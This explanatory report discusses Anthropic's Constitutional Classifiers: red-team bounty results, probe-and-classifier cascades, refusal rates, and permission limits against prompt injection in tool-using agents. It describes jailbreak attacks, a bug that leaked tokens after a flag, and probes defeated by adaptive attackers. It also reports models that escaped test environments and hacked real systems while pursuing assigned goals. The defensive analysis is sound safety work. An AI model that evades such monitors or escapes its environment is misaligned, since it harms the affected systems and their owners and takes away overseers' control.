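Anthropic calls its own guards Constitutional Classifiers. The "constitution" is a list of rules about what is allowed, such as explaining high-school chemistry, and what is forbidden, such as acquiring restricted chemicals. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) used a language model to write training examples from these rules, then translated and reworded the examples and added known types of jailbreak. One classifier checked the prompt. Another predicted, after each token of the answer,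 whether the complete answer would be harmful, and could stop it midway.

The researchers invited 405 people to attack a prototype, with rewards of up to $15,000. In an estimated 3,000 or more hours of attempts, nobody found a universal jailbreak, a single method that gets detailed answers to nearly all questions in a forbidden field. One apparent success resulted from a software error that let users receive up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged an answer.

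The prototype refused too many harmless requests to be practical. According to Anthropic's *next generation constitutional classifiers*, a later version cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4% in automated tests. It required 23.7% more computation and raised refusals on ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points.

In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) describe a successor to Constitutional Classifiers. They replaced the separate prompt and response checks with an "exchange classifier" that reads the answer together with the question. This took more computation, so they turned it into a cascade, in which a fast check runs first. They then replaced the fast check with a linear probe, a very simple classifier that works on the protected model's activations. The model computes these anyway, so the probe adds almost no computation. For one open model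 with 27 billion parameters, a probe would need about 377,000 operations per token, while a separate guard with four billion parameters would need about 8 billion.

In the final system, the probe monitors every conversation and passes about 5.5% of them to a classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5. The verdict on those conversations depends on an average of the two scores, weighted 55% to the probe and 45% to the classifier. The table counts attacks that got detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions.

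| System | Computation (original design = 100) | Serious failures found | Real queries refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and response classifiers | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Cascade of two classifiers | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

The saving in computation is large and well supported, although part of it comes from newer models and more efficient software. The improvement in security is less certain because testers found so few failures. If the final system were no better than the cascade of two classifiers, they would still have found at most one failure about half the time. Anthropic also advertises an 87% drop in refusals, measured against the 2025 system's rate of 0.38%. The drop from the 0.073% in the table is about a third.

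### What an outside firewall cannot read

The probe needs the model's activations, which a provider doesn't share with outside firewalls. It also seems to make different mistakes from an ordinary classifier. Cunningham and colleagues found that, on jailbreak attempts, the probe's scores correlated less with an external classifier's scores than two external classifiers' scores did with each other, so combining the probe with one classifier worked better than combining two classifiers. They chose the best weights for combining the scores using the test data, which slightly overstates the result, but equal weights did nearly as well.

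Anthropic argues that internal activations are much harder for an attacker to manipulate than a model's output. Alotaibi and Ahmed's results suggest that this depends on what the attacker knows about the probe. One of their probes distinguished ordinary harmful prompts from harmless ones well, with an AUROC of 0.93, but blocked none of the attacks designed with knowledge of it. But Anthropic's probe is more sophisticated and uses every layer of the model, and outsiders can't measure its scores as the simulated attacker could.

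Public comparisons such as BELLS-O leave out these classifiers because outsiders can't test them separately. Anthropic provides them only as part of its Claude service, and a probe trained on one model's activations won't work on another model. An outside tester who gets a refusal often can't tell whether it came from the classifier or from Claude's own training. Sharma and colleagues also withheld some details for security reasons. Even if Anthropic released the classifiers, a general benchmark would not suit them, since the published versions cover only chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Their low refusal rate is partly due to this narrow task, so it can't be compared with the rate of a guard that covers a dozen kinds of harm.

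A model's release date can depend on these classifiers. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, quotes him as saying the classifiers were "not yet at the standard" that more capable models require. Johnson treats this pause and the six-week delay as the same thing, but according to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, the six weeks apply to the pretraining of a future model.

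The pause is consistent with January's good test results, which came from a system guarding Claude Sonnet 4.5. A stronger model can give an attacker more help each time a classifier fails, so the same miss rate is less acceptable.

### Limiting what an agent can do

If an agent has access to tools, an attack that its guards miss can make it take a harmful action. Suppose a shop's agent can issue refunds and receives 1,000 prompt injections a month. If its guards stop 98% of them, 20 get through. If the agent can refund up to $2,000 at a time, and each successful attack leads to one refund, the shop could lose $40,000. A limit of $50 per refund would reduce this to $1,000. To get the same reduction from detection alone, the guards would have to stop 99.95% of the attacks, and no guard in the agent tests described earlier came close to that reliably.

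The limit has to be in the software that issues the refunds, where the model cannot change it. Ansari points out that much of an agent's ability comes from the software around the model, which gives it tools, memory and outside resources. That software can also restrict which tools the agent uses, whose data it reads and which actions need a person's approval.

Limits also work when there is no attacker. Johnson reports that in the summer of 2026, models from several companies escaped their test environments and in some cases hacked into real systems while pursuing an assigned goal. A detector for malicious prompts would have had nothing to find if the assignment was harmless, but a model without network access could not have reached those systems.

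Permissions can't replace detectors, because an agent can do harm within its limits. It might send a $49 refund to the wrong person, or reveal an address it needs for its work. Strict limits also inconvenience honest customers. Someone owed $200 would have to wait for an employee to approve the refund.
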